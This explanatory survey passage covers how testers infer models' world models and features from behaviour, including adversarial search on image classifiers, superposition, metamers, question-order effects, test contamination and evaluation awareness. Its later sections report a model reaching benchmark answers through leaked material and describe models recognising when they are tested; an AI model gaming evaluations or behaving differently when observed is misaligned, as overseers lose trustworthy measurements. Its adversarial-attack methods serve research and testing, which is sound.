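An agent can be perfect at goals that end with its next step without knowing any of these probabilities. Suppose the robot's goal is to have the door open at the next step, and it can push or pull. It only has to choose the action that is more likely to work. If it pushes, the tester learns only that pushing is at least as likely to work as pulling. Pushing would be optimal whether both actions work 1% of the time or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's choices on one-step goals put no limit on any probability.

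A one-step goal cannot make the robot weigh the door opening against the door staying shut, because if either result satisfies the goal, the robot succeeds whatever it does. The longer goals avoid this by making the robot commit to an outcome before it pushes the door.

### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures instead of counting successes. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps of experience, with ten agents for each amount.

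| Steps of experience | Average error, goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals. This makes *d* equal to 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well, because the agents had low failure rates on average. The theorem's condition is therefore stricter than necessary, at least in this small environment.

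The average errors probably cover only transitions that can happen. There are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and most have a probability of zero, so a tester who always answered "zero" would have an average error of just 0.05 across all of them.

The errors hardly fell beyond depth 50, probably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned, which deeper questions cannot correct. Ten thousand random steps give an average of 100 tries for each pair of state and action. If an outcome has a probability of 0.2, its frequency in 100 tries will typically be off by about 0.03, which is close to the error in the table.

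The researchers built these agents to learn an explicit world model and plan with it. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a world model that is known to exist. The experiment didn't test the harder case of inferring the internal structure of agents trained without an explicit model.

### Agents that choose at random or cannot see

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that their failure rate is below one half. A robot that chooses left or right by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, because the chances of the two alternatives add up to one. Its failure rate is therefore never above one half, even though its turns contain no information about the door.

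The guarantee is also weaker for agents that choose at random. With 500 pushes, *p* = 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.4, the bound is 0.043, compared with 0.026 for a deterministic agent. The tester needs to know which turn the robot makes more often, so with black-box access they would have to restart it and ask each question many times.

Cifuentes also proves the same result for agents that cannot fully see their environment, even if every state looks the same to them. Such an agent can wander at random until it reaches the door and pushes it. Since it has unlimited time, it will eventually complete all its pushes, and its only real decision is the first turn. To be a good decision, that turn must still depend on how often the door opens.

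This extension requires the goals to refer to the true states, so the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without any information about the probabilities. The extension also requires that there be no penalty for taking a long time, since wandering at random might not be optimal if there were one.

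Much simpler goals are also enough. "At most 3 openings in ten pushes" covers 176 sequences of results, whereas Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, such as two openings in a row or ten failures in a row. When *p* is 0.3, two openings in a row have a chance of 9%, ten failures 2.8%, and three openings 2.7%. An optimal robot would then choose two openings over ten failures, but ten failures over three openings. Only values of *p* between about 0.245 and 0.302 fit both choices. But the second comparison is so close that a robot with a failure rate of 5% could choose either way.

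### Agents that are good at only some things

Deeper goals improve the estimate only while the agent's failure rate stays within the limit the tester allows. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any limit below 1, the agent's failure rate will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. This applies to any imperfect agent that doesn't choose at random and whose action depends only on its goal and present state. The failure rate rises because small weaknesses multiply over repeated steps. For example, if a robot is 90% as good as possible at one step, and a goal requires that step 50 times, its chance of success may be only 0.5% of the best possible.

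Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time and require good performance only on goals that depend on it. They have the robot choose between a goal of exactly *r* openings and a goal of exactly *r* + 1. With ten pushes and *p* = 0.3, the chances of exactly 2, 3 and 4 openings are 23.3%, 26.7% and 20.0%, so an optimal robot prefers 3 to both 2 and 4. These choices place *p* between 3/11 and 4/11, and the researchers take the midpoint, 0.318, as their estimate.

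This gives a better guarantee at small depths, but the paper's procedure takes the true probability as an input. It certifies a transition if the agent's choices agree with that probability, so a tester who doesn't know the environment can't complete the check. Lu and colleagues also show that, for goals outside those an agent handles well, no model built from its behaviour is sure to match the real environment.

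### What the theorem leaves open about internal structure

Richens and colleagues show that the probabilities are present in the agent's policy, the rule that determines its action from its situation and goal. They note that this doesn't show how the agent uses the information, or whether it plans.

Someone could build the warehouse robot as a lookup table with one row for each choice the tester might offer. The row for *k* = 2 would contain "right" and the row for *k* = 3 would contain "left". A tester could recover *p* ≈ 0.3 from this table even though the table doesn't contain that number and the robot calculates nothing. Whoever filled in the table must have had information about the door or kept the rows that worked. The table therefore reflects information about the door, but the robot needn't store that information in a separate component that its other parts use.

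Recovering a world model from an agent's choices is one part of the agent-structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also contain a world model, a representation of its goals, and a process that uses both to choose actions. The good regulator theorem of 1970 was an earlier attempt at an answer, and people often summarise it as the claim that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows only that an ideal controller acts without randomness, under several strong assumptions. A controller that does the same thing in every state would qualify. Their own theorem establishes much more, since the information it recovers is enough to predict the environment, but it covers only the world model.

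The size of the table is a better reason to expect something more compact. The experiment's environment has 100 state-action pairs, which form about 10³⁰ different sets, and "reach something in this set" is a separate goal for each. An agent that does well on goals drawn at random from such a collection is unlikely to be a plain table, just as a model that gets random ten-digit sums right is unlikely to have memorised them. But the tester's procedure uses only a small family of goals for each transition, so passing it is not evidence that the agent would do well across the whole collection.

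A tester could look for a shared component by measuring an agent's estimate of the same probability in several tasks. Suppose a robot's choices imply that a door opens 40% of the time, but the true figure is 30%. If the robot makes the same mistake when it counts openings, when it compares runs, and when it decides whether to take the door or a longer way round, a single stored estimate would explain all three results. A lookup table would have to contain the same mistake in many unrelated rows to produce them. Different estimates in different tasks would be evidence against a single component.

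The test can also miss an agent's world model. An agent may have an accurate model but plan badly, so its choices don't reflect what it has learned. White-box methods might still find the model in its activations. Richens and colleagues offer a version of the theorem for agents with wrong beliefs, in which the agent performs well according to its own model rather than in the real world. The procedure then recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't provide evidence that one exists.

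### Predicting decisions in a changed environment

Even an agent with a good world model can be unpredictable in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an agent that always takes the action that is best according to its world model. They assume the model correctly predicts each action's effects in the training environment, and ask when an observer who has seen only that environment can rule out a decision in a new one.

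The main example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients had good blood pressure. A cured half of those patients and B cured all of them. The system now has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment under these conditions. A might cure none or all of them, so its overall cure rate could be from 20% to 80%. For B, the range is 40% to 100%.

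Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree with everything in the training data. In the first, treatment A would cure 20% of the new patients and treatment B would cure 80%. In the second, A would cure 80% and B 40%. A system with the first model would choose B and a system with the second would choose A, but both would behave the same way in training.

The result depends on how much of the new situation already occurred in training. If 90% of patients already had good blood pressure, the unseen 10% could close a gap of at most ten percentage points between the treatments. With a larger gap, the observer could rule out the worse treatment. Training in several environments also helps, because each one rules out some possible world models. But if the system learns only that something has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

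All this assumes that the observer can measure what the system is trying to achieve. If the system has learned to pursue something else, such as its own idea of health, the observer needs to know how closely that goal tracks the measured one. Otherwise, the observer can't use the training data to predict the system's choices in the new environment.

Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, however much of it is observed. For example, under one definition, a decision is fair if its outcome would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so any behaviour is compatible both with a system whose model treats its decisions as fair and with one whose model does not.

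Harm is easier to estimate, if it means leaving someone worse off than another decision would have. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of patients and treatment B cures 70%. The patients harmed by choosing B are those whom only A would have cured. They must make up between 10% and 30% of all patients, and the system's model may imply any figure in that range.

Recovering an agent's probabilities with the door-pushing method would not remove these limits. As Richens and colleagues point out, the probability of each next state doesn't determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. If a warehouse light always comes on as the door opens, the door may switch on the light, or the light's circuit may release the door. A robot could achieve every goal in the warehouse without distinguishing the two, as long as nobody removes the bulb.

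### Same place, same continuations

Many models only continue sequences, so a tester can't give them the kind of goals the theorem requires. The tester can instead check whether such a model treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. If one taxi goes north and then east, and another goes east and then north, they may end up at the same corner, with the same streets open to both. A model that represents the taxi's position should therefore allow the same continuations after either route.

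Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two measures in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Their same-state test compares the continuations a model allows after two histories that lead to the same state. Their different-state test checks whether, given two histories that lead to different states, the model finds the continuations possible from one but not the other. Both tests require the true map or rules, but no access to the model's activations.

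A simpler test would check whether each predicted step is legal, but this can badly overrate a model. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. As in Moore's theorem, two states may allow the same next step and differ only much later, so the tester has to compare longer continuations.

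Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, using real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after the researchers randomly altered the street lengths, and one from random walks. Almost every next turn the models predicted was legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new journeys.

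| Training routes | Same-state score | Distinguishing continuations found | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with detours at 10% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest with altered lengths | 5% | 24% | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 99% | 100% |

Some possible causes of the low scores are compatible with a good map. A model that knows every street but has learned to take only the shortest route will reject many legal turns, which lowers its score on the different-state test. When street lengths vary, earlier turns are a clue to which streets are currently short, so a good predictor might reasonably treat two histories differently even if they end at the same corner.

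The model trained on random walks still failed the same-state test half the time, and neither explanation accounts for this well, because earlier turns in a random walk have little bearing on the next one. But the scoring is strict. The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave each of its turns a probability above 1%, and a pair of histories failed if the model allowed even one continuation after one history but not the other. A turn with a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other would fail the pair.

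The detours provide separate evidence. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a way to reach the destination. A driver with a map needs only the current corner and the destination, so a detour shouldn't matter much. But when just 1% of turns were detours, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69% for the model trained on shortest routes. After a detour, the route so far no longer looks like any in the training data, and the model's predictions evidently depend on that route as well as on the taxi's position.

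The model trained on random walks did much better, completing 74% of its routes even when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns. But its routes did not fit together into a sensible map either. When Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the streets from its directions, they needed impossible ones, such as a street labelled north-west that ran east. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one.

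The researchers also used white-box access to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to identify the taxi's current intersection. It was right at least 91% of the time for all three models. The activations therefore contained information about the taxi's position even though the models' behaviour was inconsistent about it, so finding information inside a model does not show that the model uses it reliably.

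These results are consistent with the theorem about general agents. "Eventually reach this corner" is a goal of depth 1, however many turns the route takes, and the theorem provides no useful guarantee at that depth. The taxi models were very good at this narrow kind of goal. If they had also been good at long sequences of goals with alternatives, their choices would have had to contain an accurate map.

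The same gap between performance and consistency appeared in language models. Vafa and colleagues gave eight of them, including GPT-4, puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed all the seats. The same-state test gave a model different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, and checked whether it then accepted the same further statements. GPT-4 scored 21% on this test, and the eight models ranged from 8% to 53%. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current models, but they show that a model can solve every fully specified puzzle without consistently tracking which arrangements are possible when the clues are incomplete.

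## Inputs found by adversarial search

The taxi models seemed almost perfect on ordinary journeys, and it took detours to expose their inconsistent maps. In an adversarial search, a tester uses a program to look for inputs that expose a weakness. The program repeatedly alters an input, keeping the changes that move the output towards a chosen result. Much of this research is on image classifiers, where the usual aim is to make the classifier give a different label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example.

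An adversarial search can show that a classifier mislabels a particular altered photograph, but not how common such photographs are. Testers can estimate an error rate from a random sample. If the classifier mislabels 300 of 10,000 randomly chosen photographs, its error rate on photographs of that kind is about 3%.

A search can also find errors that random testing would almost never find. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, which we can scale to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is positive, and that a photograph scores 0.5. If a tester raises or lowers every number by 0.03 at random, most of the effects cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.017. If the tester instead lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with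 a negative one, the effects add up and the score falls by 0.92, which changes the label even though each number still moves by only 0.03.

The program finds these directions using the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each number in the image changes slightly. A standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a small step in the most damaging direction, trims any change that exceeds the permitted size, and repeats. A computer can calculate the whole gradient at once if the tester has white-box access. With black-box access to precise scores or probabilities, the tester can estimate it by raising and lowering each number in turn, which takes 6,144 queries for one step on this image. The tester can also run the search on a different network, to which they have white-box access, and try the result on the hidden one, since adversarial examples often work on networks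 other than the one they were made for.

### Accuracy against the size of the change

The intensity of these tests is *e*, the largest change the search may make to an image. One common measure of a change is the largest difference in any single number in the image. Brightness usually has levels from 0 to 255, so *e* = 8/255 lets each number change by up to eight levels. Another measure is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *VanillaBench* (2026) draws on RobustBench, a public ranking of networks trained to resist such changes. For the first measure, RobustBench sets *e* to 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and to 4/255 for the larger ImageNet.

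At each *e*, an image counts as correct only if the search finds no permitted change that makes the label wrong. Plotting accuracy against *e* gives a response curve that starts at the classifier's ordinary accuracy and can only fall. If the search never missed, the height of the curve at *e* would be the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and that lie further than *e* from the nearest boundary with another label. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes measurements of two networks that do equally well on unchanged images, using 1,000 images from ImageNet:

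| Network | Unchanged images | *e* = 4/255, gradient search | *e* = 4/255, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | 75.3% | 50.1% | 47.0% |

AutoAttack combines four search methods and finds errors that the gradient search misses. A better search might find still more, so the measured accuracy is only an upper limit on the true accuracy. The curve also stops being informative when *e* is large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, because the new label is then correct.

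### What the smallest change reveals

Suppose a classifier measures two features of an animal photograph, the pointedness of the ears, *x*, and the fineness of the fur pattern, *y*. It calculates 7*x* + 24*y* − 13.7 and answers "cat" if the result is positive. A photograph with *x* = 0.6 and *y* = 0.5 scores 2.5. Here are three ways to bring the score down to zero, where the label changes:

| Change | Change in *x* | Change in *y* | Distance |
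| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ears only | −0.357 | 0 | 0.357 |
| Fur only | 0 | −0.104 | 0.104 |
| Smallest possible | −0.028 | −0.096 | 0.100 |

The smallest change is almost entirely a change to the fur. Its two parts are in the ratio 7 to 24, the same as the weights, because a change of a given length moves a weighted sum most when it points in the same direction as the weights. A tester who finds the smallest successful change therefore learns the relative weights the classifier gives the two features.

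This works only if *e* is a straight-line distance. If the limit applies to each feature separately, the most effective change lowers both features by the full amount, and the score reaches zero when each has fallen by 2.5/31, or about 0.081. These equal changes show that both weights are positive, but not that one is more than three times the other.

For small changes to any one image, a neural network behaves roughly as if it applied a fixed weight to each pixel. The smallest change that alters its classification shows what the network is sensitive to near that image, which may differ for other images.

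### Training on images that look mislabelled

Most adversarial changes look like faint noise to people. The classifier might be malfunctioning on these inputs, or the noise might contain patterns that people can't see but that help identify the classes in ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations.

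They took a picture of, say, a dog and altered it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. Then they labelled it "cat", even though it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on only these apparently mislabelled pictures, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other they based it on the original class, so that every dog picture might be labelled "cat".

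| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary Restricted ImageNet images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label set by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would call dogs cats and score below the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10. The new networks could score well only by learning from the faint alterations, so the alterations must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the new class. The original network must respond to those patterns too, since they changed its answer.

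Ilyas and colleagues call these patterns non-robust features. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small adversarial change can destroy or reverse that correlation. Training a network only for accuracy does not favour ears over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well. The experiment also helps to explain why adversarial examples made for one network can fool others. The researchers tried five network designs, and those that learned most from the altered pictures were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

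The researchers used gradients from the original network to alter the pictures. Only this step requires white-box access or many queries. After that, they only had to train their own networks and record the labels.

The result doesn't show that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite a set of adversarial examples that Preetum Nakkiran constructed, from which a network cannot learn to classify ordinary images. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots specific to one set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many are small parts of meaningful features, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless quirks of the photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful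 they are, arguing that if they are as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

### Features that share neurons

A different explanation involves how a network stores features. Many researchers think that a network represents each feature as a direction in its activations, and that it can represent more features than it has neurons by letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. This works because any one image contains only a few of the features, so overlapping features seldom interfere with each other.

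Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps slightly with the directions for 50 other features, so that each of them, at full strength, adds 0.1 to the network's reading for "wheel". If an ordinary photograph contains three of them, they add 0.3, and the network can learn to ignore readings below 0.4. But a search can raise all 50 features at once by a tenth of full strength. This raises the reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, although the picture contains no wheel and no feature has changed much.

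*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that very small networks became more vulnerable to adversarial changes as they packed in more features, but it was tentative about extending this explanation to practical networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) developed the explanation further. Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to store 100 features in 20 neurons, and controlled how much the features overlapped by varying how often each one occurred. Networks with more overlap were generally more vulnerable. Training the networks on adversarial examples, which makes them harder to fool, also reduced the overlap.

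The evidence from a practical image classifier, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to break activations down into separate features. It reconstructed the activations more accurately when the classifier was harder to fool, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. At the classifier's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average. Images altered by repeated gradient steps activated 351, as the theory predicts, but images altered by a single step activated only 128.

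Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether overlaps predict the exact form of an adversarial change, in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In small linear networks, the most effective adversarial change follows from the same rule as in the example of ears and fur, except that one has to trace the weights back through the shared neurons. The changes found by search had a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 to the predicted ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random changes score 0. When the researchers gave the network as many internal dimensions as classes, it did not need superposition, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

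They also found that adversarial examples may transfer from one network to another because the networks arrange their features similarly. When features in the training data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and an adversarial example for one network fooled another 5% of the time. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement, the rate was 98%. A tester can measure this rate from labels alone, so a high rate could be a clue that a hidden network arranges its features like a known one. Like a language model's logits, the rate would not reveal a rotation of the internal coordinates.

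In larger image classifiers, the prediction held best under artificial conditions. When Stevinson and colleagues compressed the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two dimensions just before the final step, the overlaps between classes predicted how an adversarial change would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. The compressed network was also much less accurate, at 59% compared with 89%. Without forced compression, the correlation rose to 0.79 when the training method pushed the network to use few dimensions. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they don't claim it is the only cause.

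This account can also explain the result with the mislabelled pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that adversarial changes contain combinations of features that are individually useful, so a network trained on them learns something about ordinary images. The behaviour therefore fits both a network that uses faint patterns in the data and one whose meaningful features interfere with each other, and both may be true of the same network. Nearly all the evidence for interference comes from weights and activations, and a tester with only black-box access would struggle to tell the two explanations apart.

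### Images on which two models disagree

An adversarial search can also help a tester choose between candidate explanations. Two classifiers may agree on almost every ordinary photograph for different reasons. One might tell pets from wild animals by their bodies, and the other by the type of camera used, since owners tend to photograph pets with phones and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better equipment. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), who give this example in *Controversial stimuli*, search for images on which two models clearly disagree. At least one model must then be wrong, whatever the image shows. The cue-conflict images that set shape against texture work similarly, but the tester has to know in advance which cues to separate.

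Suppose the aim is to find an image that model A classifies as a 7 and model B classifies as a 3. The search maximises a score, which is the smallest of four numbers: A's probability for 7, one minus A's probability for 3, B's probability for 3, and one minus B's probability for 7. If A gives 90% to 7 and 5% to 3, and B gives 80% to 3 and 30% to 7, the four numbers are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.7, so the score is 0.7. (The probabilities needn't add up to one, because the models score each digit separately.) If B also classifies the image as a 7, the score is close to zero. The search starts from random noise and changes the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues aimed for a score of at least 0.75.

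Their experiments treated human vision as the black box and the networks as candidate explanations of it. They built 720 controversial images from nine digit classifiers, added 100 ordinary digits, and asked 30 people how likely each image was to contain each digit. Many images made to produce disagreement between two conventional classifiers looked meaningless to people, even though one network confidently detected a 3 and the other a 7. The best predictor of people's answers was a model that learns what images of each digit look like, instead of learning only what distinguishes one digit from another. This model has a separate network for each digit, but giving a conventional classifier ten separate networks did not make it predict people's answers as well.

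A second experiment compared seven classifiers of small photographs with 60 people. The classifier that best matched people's answers had the same architecture as one of the conventional networks, but it had also learned in training which images are likely to occur. In both experiments, people agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them, so no model fully explained their answers.

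Golan and colleagues used white-box gradients for the photographs. For the digits, they estimated gradients from the models' outputs, which is possible with black-box access to numerical scores. Each step took at least two queries per pixel, so a 784-pixel digit image needed at least 1,568 queries to each model.

A tester could study a commercial classifier this way without access to its scores, because only the tester's own networks would need to be open to inspection. They could train two networks, one to rely on shape and one on texture, build images that the two classify differently, and record which network's output the commercial classifier matches. As with any list of candidates, the classifier might match neither network.

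The approach can also extend to many candidate models. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) compared six models of face perception. Faces chosen to be controversial separated the models' representations well, but random faces did not. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) estimates that if each round of testing could eliminate half the candidates, the number of images needed would grow as 2 log₂(*N*) for *N* models, so a thousand models would take about 20 images.

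### Different images that a model treats as the same

Adversarial examples show a classifier reacting to a change that people ignore, but a classifier can also fail by ignoring a change that people would notice. In the example of ears and fur, raising *x* by 0.24 and lowering *y* by 0.07 leaves the score unchanged, because 7 × 0.24 equals 24 × 0.07. Researchers call the inputs before and after such a change metamers, a term from colour vision research, where different mixtures of light can look identical.

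Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) built metamers for vision and hearing networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded a network's activations at one stage as it processed a natural image, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. Each later stage depends only on the one before, so the later activations and the final label match too. This requires white-box access to read the activations and calculate the adjustments.

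If a network ignored only what people ignore, people should recognise its metamers. When people sorted images into 16 categories, they did well on metamers from the networks' early stages. They did little better than chance on metamers from the late stages of all ten standard vision networks, and many of these looked like noise. Metamers from speech-recognition networks gave a similar result.

The test detects differences that other tests miss. Training on images with randomly replaced textures, which had made networks rely much more on shape, did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise. Training on adversarial examples did, but a network's resistance to adversarial changes predicted poorly how recognisable its metamers were. Two modified versions of the same network were about equally resistant, but people recognised one version's metamers much more often than the other's.

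Other networks also usually failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers. This suggests that much of what the network ignores is peculiar to it, and that the task doesn't require ignoring it. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that metamers built to satisfy several networks at once could look natural and recognisable, which fits this explanation.

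Passing the test is weak evidence that a network sees the way people do. Feather and colleagues point out that a system that merely copied its input would pass, since its only metamer for an image is the image itself. Failing is more informative, but it doesn't show that the network would confuse natural images, because the search began from noise.

*MAME* defines metamers by a system's outputs, so the idea can be used with only black-box access. But the outputs have to be detailed to reveal much about the system's internals. If the tester sees only the label, any two pictures that a classifier labels "dog" are metamers, which is little evidence of how the classifier processes them. Two very different pictures with the same thousand logits would be much stronger evidence that the classifier discards the differences between them.

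### Possible is not typical

A successful search proves that an input with a certain effect exists, but such inputs can be very rare. For the pixel classifier at the start of this section, random changes of 0.03 would have to move the score by about 30 times their typical effect to change the label, so ordinary camera noise of that size would almost never do it. To estimate how often the classifier fails in use, a tester has to sample the images it will receive there, unless someone is likely to search for its errors deliberately.

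An error found by search may also have no mechanism of its own. The classifier of ears and fur has no component that mistakes cats for dogs. It applies the weights 7 and 24 to every picture, and these produce both its correct answers and its error. A tester who finds a strange output should check whether the known procedure would produce it before concluding that the model contains something hidden. Trying the same change on other images and on separately trained networks also helps, because a change that works on many of them is less likely to depend on a quirk of one network near one image.

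Even a real mechanism may behave differently under such extreme inputs. In Gorton and Lewis's classifier, images from the repeated search activated nearly three times as many features as ordinary images did, so they may reveal interactions that hardly matter for ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their new networks on ordinary photographs, which showed that the adversarial patterns also help with everyday classification.

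Golan and colleagues' results changed when they did the same. The model that best predicted people's judgements of digits overall did worse than the conventional classifiers on the 100 ordinary digits. For photographs, too, a conventional network best predicted people's judgements of the ordinary images.

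## When the model recognises the test

Researchers who infer a model's internal structure from behavioural tests assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Testing can undermine this assumption in three ways. An earlier question in a conversation can change the answer to a later one, a published test can enter a model's training data, and a model can recognise that someone is testing it.

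### Earlier questions change later answers

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Kang (2026) recounts the results in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*. Among those asked about Clinton first, 50% said yes for Clinton and 60% for Gore. Among those asked about Gore first, 68% said yes for Gore and 57% for Clinton. Gallup needed two groups because people can't forget a question they have just answered.

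A tester can give a language model both versions of the poll because the model, unlike a human subject, starts afresh in each new conversation.

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) used such restarts to measure the effect of one earlier answer in 22 open-weight models. Each conversation contained two yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?" Armstrong wrote the first answer himself, as if the model had given it, and ran the conversation once with "Yes" and once with "No". The two versions differed in a single token, so only that token could explain a difference in the second answer. In 21 of the models, switching the token changed the probability of a second "Yes" by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points.

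The direction of the first answer's effect on the second varied. For one model, a first "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely in 12% of pairs when the prompt told it to answer as a survey respondent, but in 81% when the prompt told it to act as a helpful assistant. So a tester can't correct for question order by subtracting a fixed amount.

An order effect is weak evidence about how a respondent forms answers. Across 72 sets of mostly survey data, the share of people who gave different answers to the two questions was about the same in both orders (22.1% and 22.5% in the Gallup poll). Researchers had predicted this from a model of judgement based on quantum theory, but Kang proves that a simpler rule also produces it, in which people repeat their first answer with a fixed probability and otherwise ignore it. When Kang tried the same analysis on a small language model, most of the probabilities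 were too close to 0 or 1 to distinguish between such mechanisms.

Tests that start afresh for every question miss behaviour that appears only in long conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) describes tests that reveal a task's details over several turns. It reports an average score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The researchers suspect that early attempts introduce wrong assumptions, which then persist. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves in real use, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

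A tester can study a long conversation by replaying it with one turn changed, as Armstrong did with his pairs. But they can cover only a few of the possible histories, since even ten questions can be asked in 3.6 million orders.

### Tests that enter the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published test questions and their answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and can work out half of the rest will score 65%, although it might score only 50% without the memorised answers.

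One way to check for contamination is to give a model the beginning of a test question and see whether it reproduces the rest. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did this with 50 questions and 11 models. The models' average scores were between 0.11 and 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match, so they showed little sign of having memorised the wording. Manek also found that the models gave the test's wording lower probabilities than similar questions, whereas unusually high probabilities would suggest memorisation. Neither check rules out contamination by general discussion of how people test AI models.

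The usual remedy is to keep some questions private, but these can still leak, since sending them to a model through a company's interface gives the company a copy. Testers can write new questions instead, but these may be easier or harder than the old ones, so a change in the score may not be due to memorisation.

A model that can search the web may find leaked answers during a test. Anthropic found such cases when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online. In one configuration, the company flagged 11 solutions that the model had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

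### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

Even a new question in a new conversation may look like a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers measure it mainly by asking the model to classify transcripts, by looking in its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or, with white-box access, by training a linear probe to separate tests from ordinary use.

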